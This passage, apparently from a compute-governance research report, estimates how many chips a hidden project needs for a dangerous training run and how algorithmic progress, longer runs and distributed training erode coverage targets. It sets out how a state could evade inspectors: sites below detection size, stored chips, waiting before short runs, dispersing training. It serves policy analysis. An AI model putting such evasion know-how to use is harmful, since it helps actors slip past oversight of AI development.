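The same arithmetic gives the delay when governance reduces an actor's ungoverned compute without preventing a training run. An actor with 10,000 ungoverned H100s instead of 29,000 could still complete a run of 10²⁶ FLOP in 290 days. With 2,900, it would take almost three years.

Plan A, a US-China agreement proposed by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, relies on a much longer delay. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), the group estimates that inspectors could track down 98.5% of existing chips. It calculates that a state that hid the other 1.5% would need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly build better successors. But 1.5% of 20 million H100e is 300,000, enough to train ten models of 10²⁶ FLOP in the first 100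 days. Governance could therefore delay an intelligence explosion, the main concern of Plan A, without preventing any of those runs.

The absolute amount may be larger still by the time such an agreement begins. Comments on *Additional research for Plan A*, a post from the AI Futures Project, quote its estimate that China could divert between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI compute without giving the United States unambiguous evidence. They put the median size of the hidden stock at 1.5 million H100e before allowing for detection, enough for about 50 simultaneous runs of 10²⁶ FLOP. The decade of delay therefore depends on an assumption about research as well as on the number of chips. One reply in the same discussion explains that the plan restricts algorithmic progress but lets governed compute grow because algorithms spread to covert projects and compute does not.

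The percentage of compute covered can be a sensible measure only when the aim is to keep a rival behind. More compute generally produces better models, and Scher and Thiergart suggest that a policy concerned only with the highest capabilities at a given time may need to watch only those who control the most compute. If governance covers a share c of the world's compute, a rival who gathers a fraction f of the rest has f(1 − c)/c times as much compute as all governed actors together, whatever the size of the world's stock. With 90% coverage, a rival who gathers all the ungoverned compute has a ninth of the governed total.

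That overstates the lead, because the governed total is split among many competing companies. If the largest of them holds a tenth of the world's compute, the rival has just as much. The lead also depends on the leading companies being free to keep scaling up. If a treaty froze governed training at 10²⁶ FLOP, the rival would have a fixed target, so the absolute number of ungoverned chips would matter again.

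US export controls show how far apart the two measures can be. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100e into China through 2025. The median estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of the country's AI compute. Yet Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* says smuggling is unlikely to supply the millions of chips that Chinese companies would need to approach the largest US cloud companies. The controls could therefore preserve a US lead despite this much smuggling. But they could not prevent a particular training run if one buyer could gather all the smuggled chips, because even the lowest estimate is enough for 10²⁷ FLOP in 100 days.

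The risk of discovery can deter a violator that has enough chips, provided that it fears the consequences. For hidden chips, the chance of discovery depends heavily on the size of each site. Koopmanschap and Barten judge that inspectors could find most sites of 10,000 H100e or more if the owners didn't try to conceal them. If the owners did try, they think inspectors could not rule out sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100e. A site with 29,000 H100s falls inside that range. A government with a lot to lose might not take the risk, but one that expected a decisive advantage from a single successful run might.

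### Is a majority of the world's chips a useful target?

Governing a majority of the world's chips has no special significance in the inequality. With a stock of 20 million H100e, 51% coverage leaves 9.8 million ungoverned, enough for more than 300 simultaneous runs of 10²⁶ FLOP. That coverage would prevent such a run only if no actor could gather 0.3% of the ungoverned chips. Even for a run of 10²⁷ FLOP, the limit is about 3%.

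Covering a majority of compute does not guarantee a lead over a rival either. At 51% coverage, a rival who gathered all the ungoverned compute would have almost as much as every governed actor combined. A rival who could gather only a tenth of it would be far behind, but mostly because of the obstacles to gathering chips.

Covering a majority could be a useful step towards much higher coverage. Once most of their customers must have a governance feature, chip designers may find it cheaper to put it on every new chip than to make two versions.

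For a specific adversary, the right denominator is the compute it could obtain, not the world's total. Suppose a state could obtain at most 500,000 of the world's 20 million H100e, by any means. To keep it below 29,000, a rule would have to bind just over 471,000 of those chips, which is 94.2% of the state's potential supply but less than 2.4% of the world's stock.

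## How algorithmic progress lowers the compute needed

The compute needed for a dangerous training run falls over time because developers keep finding ways to reach the same capability with fewer operations. The coverage shares worked out so far are based on a fixed run size, so they don't reflect this decline. Analysts account for it with effective compute, which is physical training compute multiplied by the gain in algorithmic efficiency since a reference date. If training has become six times as efficient since 2025, a run of 10²⁵ FLOP today has an effective compute of 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 2025 terms.

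"Algorithms" here loosely means everything about training except the amount of arithmetic, including a network's architecture and how it is trained. The transformer, introduced in 2017, displaced an older architecture called the LSTM, and mixture-of-experts models later saved more compute by using only some of their parameters for each word. Training methods also improved, for example through a better balance between the size of a model and the amount of text it reads. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that the switch to reasoning models was worth about a tenfold increase in pretraining compute, although these models cost more to run.

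Better training data also lowers the compute needed, and *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) argues that it is the most important factor. Much of the data used to train older models was spam and badly extracted web pages. Older models probably still predict such text better than newer models do, but that skill isn't useful.

Some advances reduce the number of chips a training run needs without reducing the number of operations. FlashAttention, for example, raises chip utilisation, so a developer who uses it needs fewer chips, but the run's total for a legal threshold set in FLOP stays the same.

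The combined effect can be large. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) reports that the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 took 2.8 million chip-hours to train on H800s, while Meta's Llama 3.1 405B took 30.8 million on the better-connected H100s and performed no better. Training in 100 days would take about 1,200 chips for DeepSeek-V3 and 12,900 for Llama. The paper notes that some people doubt DeepSeek's figure.

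### Estimates of the yearly gain

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimate that the training compute needed for a given capability falls about sixfold a year. They first combined 1,324 scores, from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, into a single capability scale. They then assumed that a model's capability C depends on its training compute F as follows:

C = k log F + b

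Here k is the return to more compute, and b is the quality of the algorithms. Comparing models of different sizes that shared a training recipe gave an average k of 0.168. Fixing k at that value gives b for every model, and b rose by 0.297 a year among the most capable models. The compute needed therefore falls by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6, each year.

The weak point is k, the yearly saving in compute, because it comes from only 12 models across three generations of Meta's Llama. The first two generations imply a four- to fivefold saving per year and the third implies twentyfold, a difference Ho and colleagues could not explain. Their full range runs from no saving to fiftyfold. Their central estimate rose to ninefold when they tracked the models with the best algorithms instead of the most capable ones.

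Most other estimates from around the same time or earlier are lower. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists three: a halving of compute every eight months (about 2.8-fold a year) from Epoch AI, about threefold from a study of prices, and a guess of about fourfold by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) estimates 3.5-fold from the length of the software tasks that models can complete. At the low end, *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* (Gundlach) finds only 1.6-fold when the data and model size stay the same, which excludes some of the ways a developer would actually save compute.

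*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (Machine Intelligence Research Institute, 2025) gives a much higher estimate by measuring how soon anyone matches an existing model with less compute. It looks at models from 2023 to 2025. For each capability level, it fits a line through the successive models that reached that level with the least training compute so far. The median slope is a 16-fold reduction in training compute per year, and a weighted average gives about 60-fold. The paper's overall estimate is 20-fold, with an 80% interval from 2 to 200.

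This measure is the most relevant to a coverage rule, but it is also the easiest to inflate. Newer models may have been trained specifically for the benchmarks, and reasoning models replace some training compute with compute used when answering. The slopes for individual levels range from twofold to 30,000-fold. A critic in the comments on *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* took this spread as a sign that the method was unreliable. When asked for a forecast, though, the same critic predicted that the compute needed for one benchmark score would fall about thirteenfold in a year. Part of such a fall comes from training small models on the output of stronger ones, which a hidden project could also do.

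A sixfold yearly saving in compute is a reasonable central estimate for planning, and threefold is optimistic. Both may already be out of date. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best score on its capability index has grown almost twice as fast since April 2024 as in the two years before. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, concludes that Anthropic has probably crossed its own threshold for dramatic acceleration, which requires AI to have doubled the pace of progress in capabilities. If AI doubled the pace of algorithmic progress, a sixfold yearly saving would become 36-fold.

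### How long a coverage target lasts

If a run needs N₀ chips today and algorithmic progress cuts the compute needed by a factor of g each year, reaching the same capability will take N₀/gᵗ chips after t years. The table starts from 29,000 H100s, the number needed to complete a 10²⁶ FLOP run in 100 days.

| Yearly saving | After one year | After two years | After three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6-fold | 18,300 | 11,400 | 7,100 |
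| Threefold | 9,700 | 3,200 | 1,100 |
| Sixfold | 4,900 | 810 | 135 |
| Twentyfold | 1,500 | 73 | 4 |

The figure of four chips is hard to believe, which suggests that a twentyfold yearly rate could not continue for three years. But even at sixfold a year, a capability that takes 10²⁶ FLOP today would take less than 5 × 10²³ after three years, not much more than OpenAI used for GPT-3 in 2020.

A fixed coverage target quickly becomes inadequate as algorithms improve. If an actor can gather a tenth of the ungoverned chips in a world stock of 20 million H100e, a sixfold annual saving in training compute raises the required coverage from 98.6% today to 99.76% after one year and 99.993% after three. Over those three years, the tolerable number of ungoverned H100e falls from about 290,000 to about 1,350, and no plausible improvement in counting chips could keep up. Catching the run by sampling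 chips inside the governed pool would also take more inspections, rising from 1,700 today to about 10,000 after a year.

A target with a safety margin does last for a while. Suppose that the run needs m times as many chips as the actor can gather, and that the actor's ungoverned compute grows by a factor h each year. The margin runs out after:

t = log m / (log g + log h)

An actor with 2,900 ungoverned H100s has a tenth of the compute it needs. If it acquires no more, algorithmic progress will close the gap in 15 months if the compute needed falls sixfold a year, or in 25 months if it falls threefold. If the actor's holdings also double every year, as they would if governance covered a fixed share of a world stock that doubled annually, those times shorten to 11 and 15 months. Cutting its initial holdings to 290 chips would add only another 15 months at the sixfold rate, again assuming that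 it acquires none.

A regulator could instead lower the threshold every year to match algorithmic progress, but would have to know how fast algorithms are improving. After three years, a threshold divided by three each year would be eight times as high as one divided by six each year.

### Do the savings reach smaller clusters?

These calculations assume that a better algorithm saves the same proportion of compute on a small cluster as on a large one. Ho and colleagues make the same assumption, because they lacked the data to test it. Gundlach and colleagues tested it on small models and found that it fails for the most important advance in their study.

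Researchers examined an earlier estimate that algorithms became 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. They removed advances one at a time from a small transformer and measured how much more compute it needed to reach the same prediction error. Most advances had reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two. Together, the changes they tested made the transformer 7.9 times as efficient as an LSTM, although multiplying the individual savings would have given 21.7. Even with published estimates for the advances they did not test, the total efficiency gain was less than 100-fold.

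The missing savings seem to come from scale. A transformer needed about an eighth of an LSTM's compute to match the modest performance of the smallest models, and about a twenty-ninth to reach a better performance. Extrapolated to about 10²² FLOP, the compute of a notable model in 2023, the advantage reaches 352-fold. Gundlach and colleagues attribute 88% of the total gain they reconstruct, measured on a logarithmic scale, to two scale-dependent changes, the transformer and a better balance of model size and data. They conclude that algorithmic progress has helped large developers far more than small ones.

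The largest transformer in these experiments had 29 million parameters, so the extrapolation is long, and a small error in the slope would change the result considerably. The extrapolation also stops in 2023, before reinforcement learning became important. Some earlier experiments are weaker evidence for the same idea. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* reported that advances thought to depend on scale did little or nothing in small tests. But according to a LessWrong reply, the tests included only one such advance, which is meant to make inference more efficient, and nobody measured that effect.

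Scale-dependence could make a large difference to a coverage target. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) offers an extreme model in which capability equals min(A, T) × T, where T is training compute and A is the quality of the algorithms. Raising A above T therefore brings no further benefit. Suppose that today's dangerous run has T a hundred times as large as A. As algorithms improve, the compute needed for the same capability falls tenfold, at which point T equals A and the fall stops. The 29,000 H100s would become 2,900 and stay there, so a rule that kept every actor below 2,900 would remain sufficient however much algorithms improved.

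Nobody knows where such a floor lies, or whether there is one. A hidden cluster of 2,900 H100s can perform 10²⁵ FLOP in 100 days, several hundred times the compute at which Gundlach and colleagues estimate the transformer's advantage to be 352-fold. Its owner would therefore get the full benefit of past large advances, and would miss only future advances that need more than 10²⁵ FLOP to improve training.

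Relying on a compute floor has another problem. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* points out that researchers may have found algorithms suited to large scale because they were scaling up. A state that could not scale up would look for other kinds of algorithms.

The way companies measure progress can hide how much algorithmic gains depend on scale. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives a hypothetical example. A company trains a model with 10²⁵ FLOP in 2025 and a better one with 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 2026. Its old methods would have needed 10²⁶ FLOP to match the new model, so it reports an efficiency gain of about 3.3×. If it had used the new methods with only 10²⁵ FLOP, its old methods might have matched the result with 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, a gain of 2.5×. A coverage rule depends on how little compute the new methods need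 to match the old model. Measured that way, the gain would be smaller still if the benefits grow with scale. Developers could measure this gain cheaply, and regulators would learn more from it than from another estimate based on public benchmarks.

### Compute limits on research

Governance might also slow algorithmic progress, since researchers need compute to test ideas. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, by Peter Barnett of MIRI, examines which of 36 pretraining advances used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 a compute cap would have ruled out. Limiting every research team to eight H100s would have ruled out only about half, as would limiting each team's total operations to the number used to train OpenAI's 2019 model GPT-2. A quarter of the advances needed almost no training compute, because they were faster ways of doing the same mathematics.

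Those figures leave out failed experiments, most of the later work of confirming that an idea holds up at scale, and everything closed companies have not published. On the other hand, researchers under a cap would use compute more sparingly. The number of operations used also grew about 2.5-fold a year among advances that needed more than negligible compute. If that continues, the median advance in 2028 will take 10²⁴ FLOP, and the median team will use about 1,000 H100s. A strict cap might constrain this research by then, although a state with a few thousand hidden chips could still do the work.

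Whitfill and colleagues give compute a much larger role. In their model, algorithmic efficiency grows at a rate proportional to the growth rate of compute for experiments. If a treaty stopped that compute from growing, the percentage of training compute saved each year by better algorithms would dwindle. The model assumes that only compute limits progress and that extra researchers, human or artificial, would not help. The recent acceleration at Anthropic makes that assumption less reliable.

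Rules that only keep chips from one state do not slow discoveries in San Francisco, and that state can copy whatever leaks out. To slow the fall in compute requirements, governance would have to restrict the leading developers' research, which means covering their chips as well. Restricting research alone may not be enough. Past algorithmic advances become more valuable as developers scale up, and Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* treats this scale-dependence as moderate evidence that limits on algorithmic progress will fail without limits on compute.

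### Secrecy

Leading developers now guard their methods closely. OpenAI described GPT-2 in detail, but its report on GPT-4 four years later revealed almost nothing about architecture, data or algorithms (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023, *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*). When the evaluation group METR investigated how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, Anthropic removed most of the evidence that the investigators had found most informative. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the company wanted to withhold anything that could accelerate other developers.

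This kind of secrecy can make a coverage target last longer, because the target only has to keep up with the compute savings available to the hidden project. If a leader's methods improve sixfold a year but everyone else's improve only threefold, a tenfold margin lasts 25 months instead of 15. But Pilz and colleagues expect advances to spread through staff who change employers, leaks and independent discovery. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) concludes that proprietary advances could slow smaller developers considerably, but that those developers still catch up in the long run as long as shared progress does not fall to zero. A state intelligence service might also steal the methods. Plan A would end the secrecy by making research public.

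### When an old capability stays dangerous

Falling compute requirements let more actors reach a given level of performance, which Pilz and colleagues call the access effect. They also let an actor who spends the same amount as before get a better model, which they call the performance effect. Their analysis includes cheaper hardware as well as better algorithms. Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021, which put it within reach of almost anyone. By then the largest developers had moved on to much harder problems.

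If everyone has the same algorithms, a leader with a hundred times as much compute as a hidden project keeps a hundred times as much effective compute, however fast the algorithms improve. But the project can reach the leader's present capability in about 2.6 years if the compute needed falls sixfold each year, or 4.2 years if it falls threefold. Whether that matters depends on what the capability can do against defenders who have more capable AI by then.

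In cybersecurity, defenders with stronger models can find and fix flaws before attackers with weaker models exploit them, so a capability that was alarming at the frontier may do much less harm three years later. If so, compute rules that preserve the defenders' lead would still be useful long after they stopped preventing any particular training run.

A compute lead may not be enough to defend against biological weapons. Pilz and colleagues warn that even a very capable protein model may not find a cure for a toxin designed with a somewhat weaker one. A lead also loses its value where performance has a ceiling, because everyone else catches up once the leader stops improving. For capabilities like these, a compute lead provides time to prepare, such as by developing vaccines or restricting dangerous materials. A rule meant to keep them out of reach permanently has to allow fewer ungoverned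 chips every year.

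## How long a run on a small cluster can last

A project with too few ungoverned chips can make up for some of the shortage by training for longer. Baker and colleagues decline to say exactly how big a "large-scale" cluster is, partly because a slightly smaller one can do the same work in slightly more time. The table shows this trade-off between size and time for much smaller clusters, assuming 40% utilisation.

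| H100s | Time to reach 10²⁶ FLOP | FLOP in one year |
|---|---|---|
| 29,000 | 100 days | 3.6 × 10²⁶ |
| 10,000 | 290 days | 1.2 × 10²⁶ |
| 3,000 | 970 days | 3.7 × 10²⁵ |
| 300 | 27 years | 3.7 × 10²⁴ |
| 16 | 500 years | 2 × 10²³ |

The last row matters because *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft treaty, would let anyone keep up to 16 H100s without monitoring. The draft assumes 8-bit arithmetic and 50% utilisation, so its times are shorter than the table's. Sixteen H100s would take 7.3 days to reach 10²² FLOP, where the treaty starts to require monitoring, and two years to reach 10²⁴, where it bans training. Scher and colleagues call the two-year run "somewhat impractical". It is physically possible, but the model's training methods would be two years old by the time the run finished.

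### Why a longer run can produce a worse model

Suppose that a project wants the best model it can have by a set date. It fixes its methods when training starts, while the best available methods keep improving at a continuous rate g. (A sixfold yearly saving in compute means that g is ln 6, or about 1.79.) If the run lasts L years, its methods are L years old when it ends, so its useful output is proportional to:

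L × e^(−gL)

In the product L·e^(−gL), L is the extra compute from a longer run and e^(−gL) is the loss from using older methods, where g is the continuous rate at which methods improve. The derivative, e^(−gL)(1 − gL), is zero when L = 1/g, so the best length is 6.7 months if methods improve sixfold a year and 10.9 months if they improve threefold. Beyond that length, the project would get a better model by starting later.

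A run slightly longer or shorter than the best length loses little useful output, and one twice the best length still produces 74% as much as the best run that the same chips could finish on the same day. By the same comparison, a 970-day run produces only 11% as much at the sixfold rate, or 43% at the threefold rate.

The people running a hidden project may have no deadline and want a particular capability as soon as possible. *The Effects of Moore's Law and Slacking on Large Computations* (Gottbrath, Bailin and colleagues, 1999) solves this version of the problem for a scientist with a fixed budget, assuming that computers double in speed every 18 months. If a calculation would take more than 26 months on a machine bought today, the scientist will finish sooner by waiting a while and then buying a faster one.

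The same mathematics also applies to better algorithms. If a run would take N years with today's methods, and N is more than 1/g, the project would finish soonest by waiting (1/g) × ln(gN) years and then training for 1/g years. If better algorithms cut the compute needed sixfold each year, a project with 3,000 H100s would wait about ten months, train for about seven, and match today's 10²⁶ FLOP model after 17 months instead of 32. At the threefold rate, it would need 23 months. Even a project with 300 H100s, which would need 27 years with today's methods, could match that model in under three years at the sixfold rate.

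Chip shortages therefore delay a patient project much less than the first table suggests. This holds only if the project can obtain the new methods and they work as well on a small cluster as on a large one, neither of which is certain.

### Epoch AI's limit and real training runs

*The longest training run* (Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2022), a report for Epoch AI, applied this argument to AI. A developer that waits can buy faster chips for the same money and use better algorithms. Accounting for both, the report found that training runs should last less than 14 to 15 months. Sevilla and colleagues suspected that even this was too long, because their estimate of algorithmic progress came from image recognition and language models seemed to be improving faster. Epoch AI later repeated the calculation with newer rates and got 8.6 months, with a range from 6.1 to 14.2.

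The table compares these limits with those for methods alone, and with one for a treaty that slows progress.

| What improves while a project waits | Yearly improvement | Best run length |
|---|---|---|
| Chips, 2022 estimate | 1.3-fold | 3.6 years |
| Chips and methods, 2022 estimates | 1.3-fold and 1.7-fold | 14–15 months |
| Chips and methods, updated | 1.35-fold and threefold | 8.6 months |
| Methods only | Threefold | 10.9 months |
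| Methods only | Sixfold | 6.7 months |
| Chips, methods and budgets under a treaty | 6%, 50% and 3% | 24 months |

Growing budgets are another reason to wait, and they cut the 2022 limit to 6.5 months. They matter less if the developer can add newly bought chips to a run already under way, in which case the limit is 10.2 months, according to an analysis Epoch AI added in May 2026.

Most frontier runs have been much shorter than any of these limits. In Epoch AI's records, GPT-4 took 95 days, Gemini 1.0 Ultra took 100 days and Grok 3 took 90 days. Some developers with less compute trained for longer. Falcon-180B, from the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi, took 180 days, and LG's EXAONE 4.0 took 133 days. Each of these two runs used about as much compute as 600 H100s would supply in the same time at 40% utilisation. The longest runs in the records trained game-playing systems, DreamerV3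 for 272 days and OpenAI Five for 296 days.

Developers have mostly scaled up by adding chips. Epoch AI's *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training* compares the original transformer, which took 8 GPUs 12 hours, with Llama 3.1 405B, which took about 16,000 GPUs around two months. The number of chips grew 2,000-fold and the training time about 120-fold. Still, training runs for frontier language models have lengthened about 1.4-fold a year since 2020, and would reach nine months around 2027 if the trend continued. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits* attributes about a third of recent growth in training compute to longer runs. Once runs stop lengthening, developers will have to add chips faster to keep compute growing at the same rate.

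A LessWrong post, *Empirical evidence against the longest training run*, examined 95 runs and concluded that developers do not reason this way. On average, the runs used chips two and a half years out of date, so their developers were hardly timing them to catch the newest hardware. New generations of chips arrive only every year or two, so delaying a run by a few months usually brings no better hardware. The chips also keep much of their value after the run, whereas in the model they are bought for that run alone.

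The post nonetheless found the longer limits plausible. An Epoch AI researcher replied that developers mostly weigh further improvement against the attention and market share they would lose by releasing late, but the researcher still expected a limit of roughly a year to hold. A secret state project has no market share to lose, so its only remaining reason to limit a run is that its methods become outdated. How much that matters depends on what the project could gain by waiting.

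### Export bans and research bans

A state that cannot buy new chips gains better methods by waiting, but not better hardware. At the threefold rate of improvement in methods, this raises the limit on a worthwhile run from 8.6 months to 10.9. An effective export ban therefore makes somewhat longer runs worthwhile, though not runs of several years.

The extra months still raise the share of chips that governance must cover, because a longer run needs fewer chips. Performing 10²⁶ FLOP takes about 29,000 H100s in 100 days, 14,000 in 6.7 months, or 8,700 in 10.9 months. If the world stock is 20 million chips and a state can gather a tenth of the ungoverned ones, the required coverage is 98.6% for the 100-day run, 99.3% for the 6.7-month run, and 99.6% for the 10.9-month run.

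A treaty that restricts research would extend the limit on run length much more. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* assumes that illicit research would continue under such a treaty but would improve methods by only 50% a year. With small improvements in chips and budgets as well, it calculates a limit of 740 days, compared with about four and a half months at today's rates of improvement. If nothing improved, a project could reasonably train for as long as its hardware lasted.

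The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues combines its compute limits with a ban on research into better algorithms, without which the limits would soon become ineffective. By slowing research, the treaty makes very long runs worthwhile, but it would still leave the project in the earlier example, with 3,000 H100s, worse off. With methods improving by 50% a year, waiting would save the project almost nothing, and it would need nearly the full 32 months to match today's 10²⁶ FLOP model, compared with 17 months at the sixfold rate.

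Progress in training methods may be speeding up. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) reports that the prediction error of OpenAI's pretrained models has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 through 2025. If better methods explain much of that speedup, the best length for a run is now less than seven months.

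### Changing methods during a run

The derivation assumes that a project cannot improve its methods once training has begun. In practice, it can change the training data or the reinforcement learning tasks halfway through, but it cannot easily replace the network's basic architecture. Suppose that it can add a share s of each year's progress, measured on a logarithmic scale, to a run already under way, and can get the rest only by starting again. The best length becomes:

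L = −ln(1 − s) / (sg)

At the sixfold rate, a project that can add half of the progress should train for about nine months, and one that can add nine-tenths should train for about 17 months.

OpenAI kept changing OpenAI Five, a system that played the video game Dota 2, during its 296 days of training, then trained a new version from scratch with the final methods. According to a comment on the LessWrong copy of *The longest training run*, the new version needed only 20% as much training and won 98% of its games against the original. The changes had let OpenAI keep improving one system throughout the run, but most of the compute would have been unnecessary if the final methods had been available from the start.

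A project can also start from a finished model, its own or someone else's, and so benefit from all the compute already used to train it. Scher and colleagues anticipate this in their draft treaty, which limits further training of models that predate it to 10²³ FLOP, a tenth of the limit for new models. On the draft's assumptions, an unmonitored cluster of 16 H100s would reach that limit in 73 days. A small cluster is therefore a more immediate problem when a strong model already exists than when the project has to train one from scratch.

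### Broken chips and limited memory

Hardware failures interrupt long runs, but developers save copies of the model at intervals, so they usually lose only the work done since the last copy. Sevilla and colleagues mention that when Meta trained its OPT model on 128 servers, the run rarely went more than a day or two before someone had to fix a fault.

Small clusters fail less often than large ones. Meta recorded 419 hardware failures in 54 days on the 16,384 H100s that trained Llama 3.1 405B, or about one for every 50,000 chip-hours. At that rate, a run of 10²⁶ FLOP would have about 1,400 failures whatever the size of the cluster. They would occur about every 1.7 hours on 29,000 chips and every 17 hours on 3,000 chips.

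A state under embargo could find it harder to replace dead chips. If every failure destroyed a chip and the state had no spares, it would lose about a sixth of its remaining chips each year, and a 970-day run would take about 3.6 years. That is a worst case, because technicians can repair many faults. So chip failure alone would slow a determined state but not stop it.

Memory is a problem mainly for the very smallest clusters. During training, a cluster's memory has to hold the whole model and several working numbers for each parameter. Sixteen H100s have 1,280 gigabytes of memory, enough to train a model of about 91 billion parameters in the simulations of *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*. A model that size can make good use of about 10²⁴ FLOP, which would take 16 H100s five years at 40% utilisation. Training a model on more data than is ideal for its size wastes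 some of the compute, and the same simulations suggest that using seven times the ideal amount wastes more than a third of the run's compute.

On 16 H100s, time therefore limits the training of an ordinary model before memory does. Memory becomes the first limit for mixture-of-experts models, because even their idle parameters must stay in memory. MAI-Thinking-1, a model from Microsoft AI (2026), uses 35 billion of its trillion parameters at a time. If it needed as much memory per parameter as in the simulations, just holding it in memory during training would take about 180 H100s. A project with very few chips could therefore struggle to use one of the main methods for saving compute. The draft treaty also caps the memory of unmonitored clusters at 1,280 gigabytes, so that nobody can avoid this limit by choosing slow chips with a lot of memory.

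### More time to be caught

A longer run gives informants, inspectors and intelligence agencies more time to discover it. If the chance of discovery is 3% a month, the total chance is about 10% over 100 days and 62% over 32 months.

But a smaller cluster should be harder to find in any given month. If the monthly risk of detection fell in proportion to the number of chips, it would roughly offset the longer run, as it does in Shavit's inspection scheme. Some risks, such as those from power use and chip purchases, probably do fall that fast. The risk that an employee talks probably falls more slowly, because even a small project needs a core of skilled staff.

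Scher and colleagues think that inspectors could easily find data centres with 100,000 chips and probably those with 10,000. They are unsure about those with 1,000, and expect finding those with fewer than 100 to be quite difficult. Inspectors could probably find a state's cluster of 29,000 H100s, but they might miss it if the state cut it to 3,000.

Waiting for better methods before training would reduce the exposure further. The 3,000 chips would run for about seven months instead of 32, and they could sit unpowered in storage until training began. *Empirical evidence against the longest training run* notes that inspectors who visit data centres only periodically might miss a short enough run. To catch a project that waits, inspectors would have to find the chips before training begins or visit every few months.

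## Spreading one training run over many small sites

A project can also divide its chips among many sites, each too small to draw attention or to need registration. Until recently, the slow links between such sites made this impractical for large models.

In ordinary training, groups of chips that each hold a copy of the model average their corrections, or gradients, after every batch of data. A gradient has one number for every parameter, and DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) calculates that exchanging one update for this model over home connections that upload 60 megabits a second would take about eight days, and that the 235,000 updates in the run would take about 5,000 years.

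### Exchanging updates less often

DiLoCo (distributed low-communication training), a method from 2023, lets each site train its own copy of the model alone for H steps. The sites then compare how far their copies have moved from the shared starting point θ. If there are M sites and θₘ is the copy at site m, the average movement is:

Δ = (1/M) × Σ (θ − θₘ)

The method treats Δ as an ordinary gradient, uses it to update the shared model, and restarts every site from the result. Traffic falls by a factor of H. Epoch AI reports that H can reach 500 with a small loss of performance. *Can Model Merging Improve Aggregation in DiLoCo?* (2026) explains that this performance loss grows with H because the copies drift further apart, which makes their average a poorer guide to the next update.

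Sites can also send less data in each exchange. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes a training run in which sites sent only the 64 largest of every 4,096 values, at two bits each, and carried the remainder over to later rounds. This compressed each exchange 146-fold. The sites exchanged updates every 30 steps, so total traffic was about 4,400 times lower than in ordinary training.

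In the original DiLoCo, every site still has to wait for the slowest one. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026), from Google, merges whatever updates have arrived instead of waiting, so a run can mix chip generations and continue when a site fails. With eight groups of chips and models of up to 9 billion parameters, the method matched the benchmark performance of ordinary training. Google DeepMind (2026) also used it to train a 12-billion-parameter model across four US regions, over links of 2 to 5 gigabits per second.

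Those speeds are a problem for hardware rules that limit link speeds. One proposal would cap traffic outside a fixed set of chips at 1 gigabyte (8 gigabits) per second, which is more than Google DeepMind had between its regions. A cap at that level would not block dispersed training, although *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* lists fixed sets among the mechanisms that would.

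### The largest dispersed runs

Lidin and colleagues trained Covenant-72B over the ordinary internet, in the largest such run by compute. They trained the 72-billion-parameter model on 1.1 trillion tokens (short pieces of text). Up to 20 participants contributed at a time, each with at least eight Nvidia B200 chips. The participants alternated between 20 minutes of training and 70 seconds of exchanging updates, so their chips were computing about 94.5% of the time.

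Covenant-72B's training run used about 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP, roughly a two-hundredth of 10²⁶. A single cluster of 140 H100s could do that in 100 days. The model scored 67.1% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, against 65.6% for Meta's Llama 2 70B, which was trained in data centres on nearly twice as much text. This is weak evidence that dispersal does not hurt performance, because Llama 2 dates from 2023 and the training data differed. The newsletter *ImportAI 449* (2026) compares Covenant-72B to models from 2023 or 2024.

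Each Covenant participant also had to hold a full copy of the model, which took the equivalent of about 20 H100s. In *Orion-100B*, Cruz describes how the company Macrocosmos tried to avoid this requirement by dividing each copy of a 100-billion-parameter model among 16 single A100s, an older Nvidia chip, in five US data centres. Training ran about 65% as fast as on chips at one site. Macrocosmos stopped after two days, when the run had used less than a seven-hundredth of Covenant-72B's compute. The run therefore shows that the method can train at a useful speed, but it was too short to show whether the method produces a good model.

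Reinforcement learning is easier to spread across sites. Sites that generate the model's attempts can use a slightly outdated copy, so they don't have to wait for each update. Epoch AI cites INTELLECT-2, for which more than 800 machines contributed attempts. In the earlier example of a run split equally between pretraining and reinforcement learning, the latter took four-fifths of the chips. Much of a modern run's hardware may therefore not need fast links between sites.

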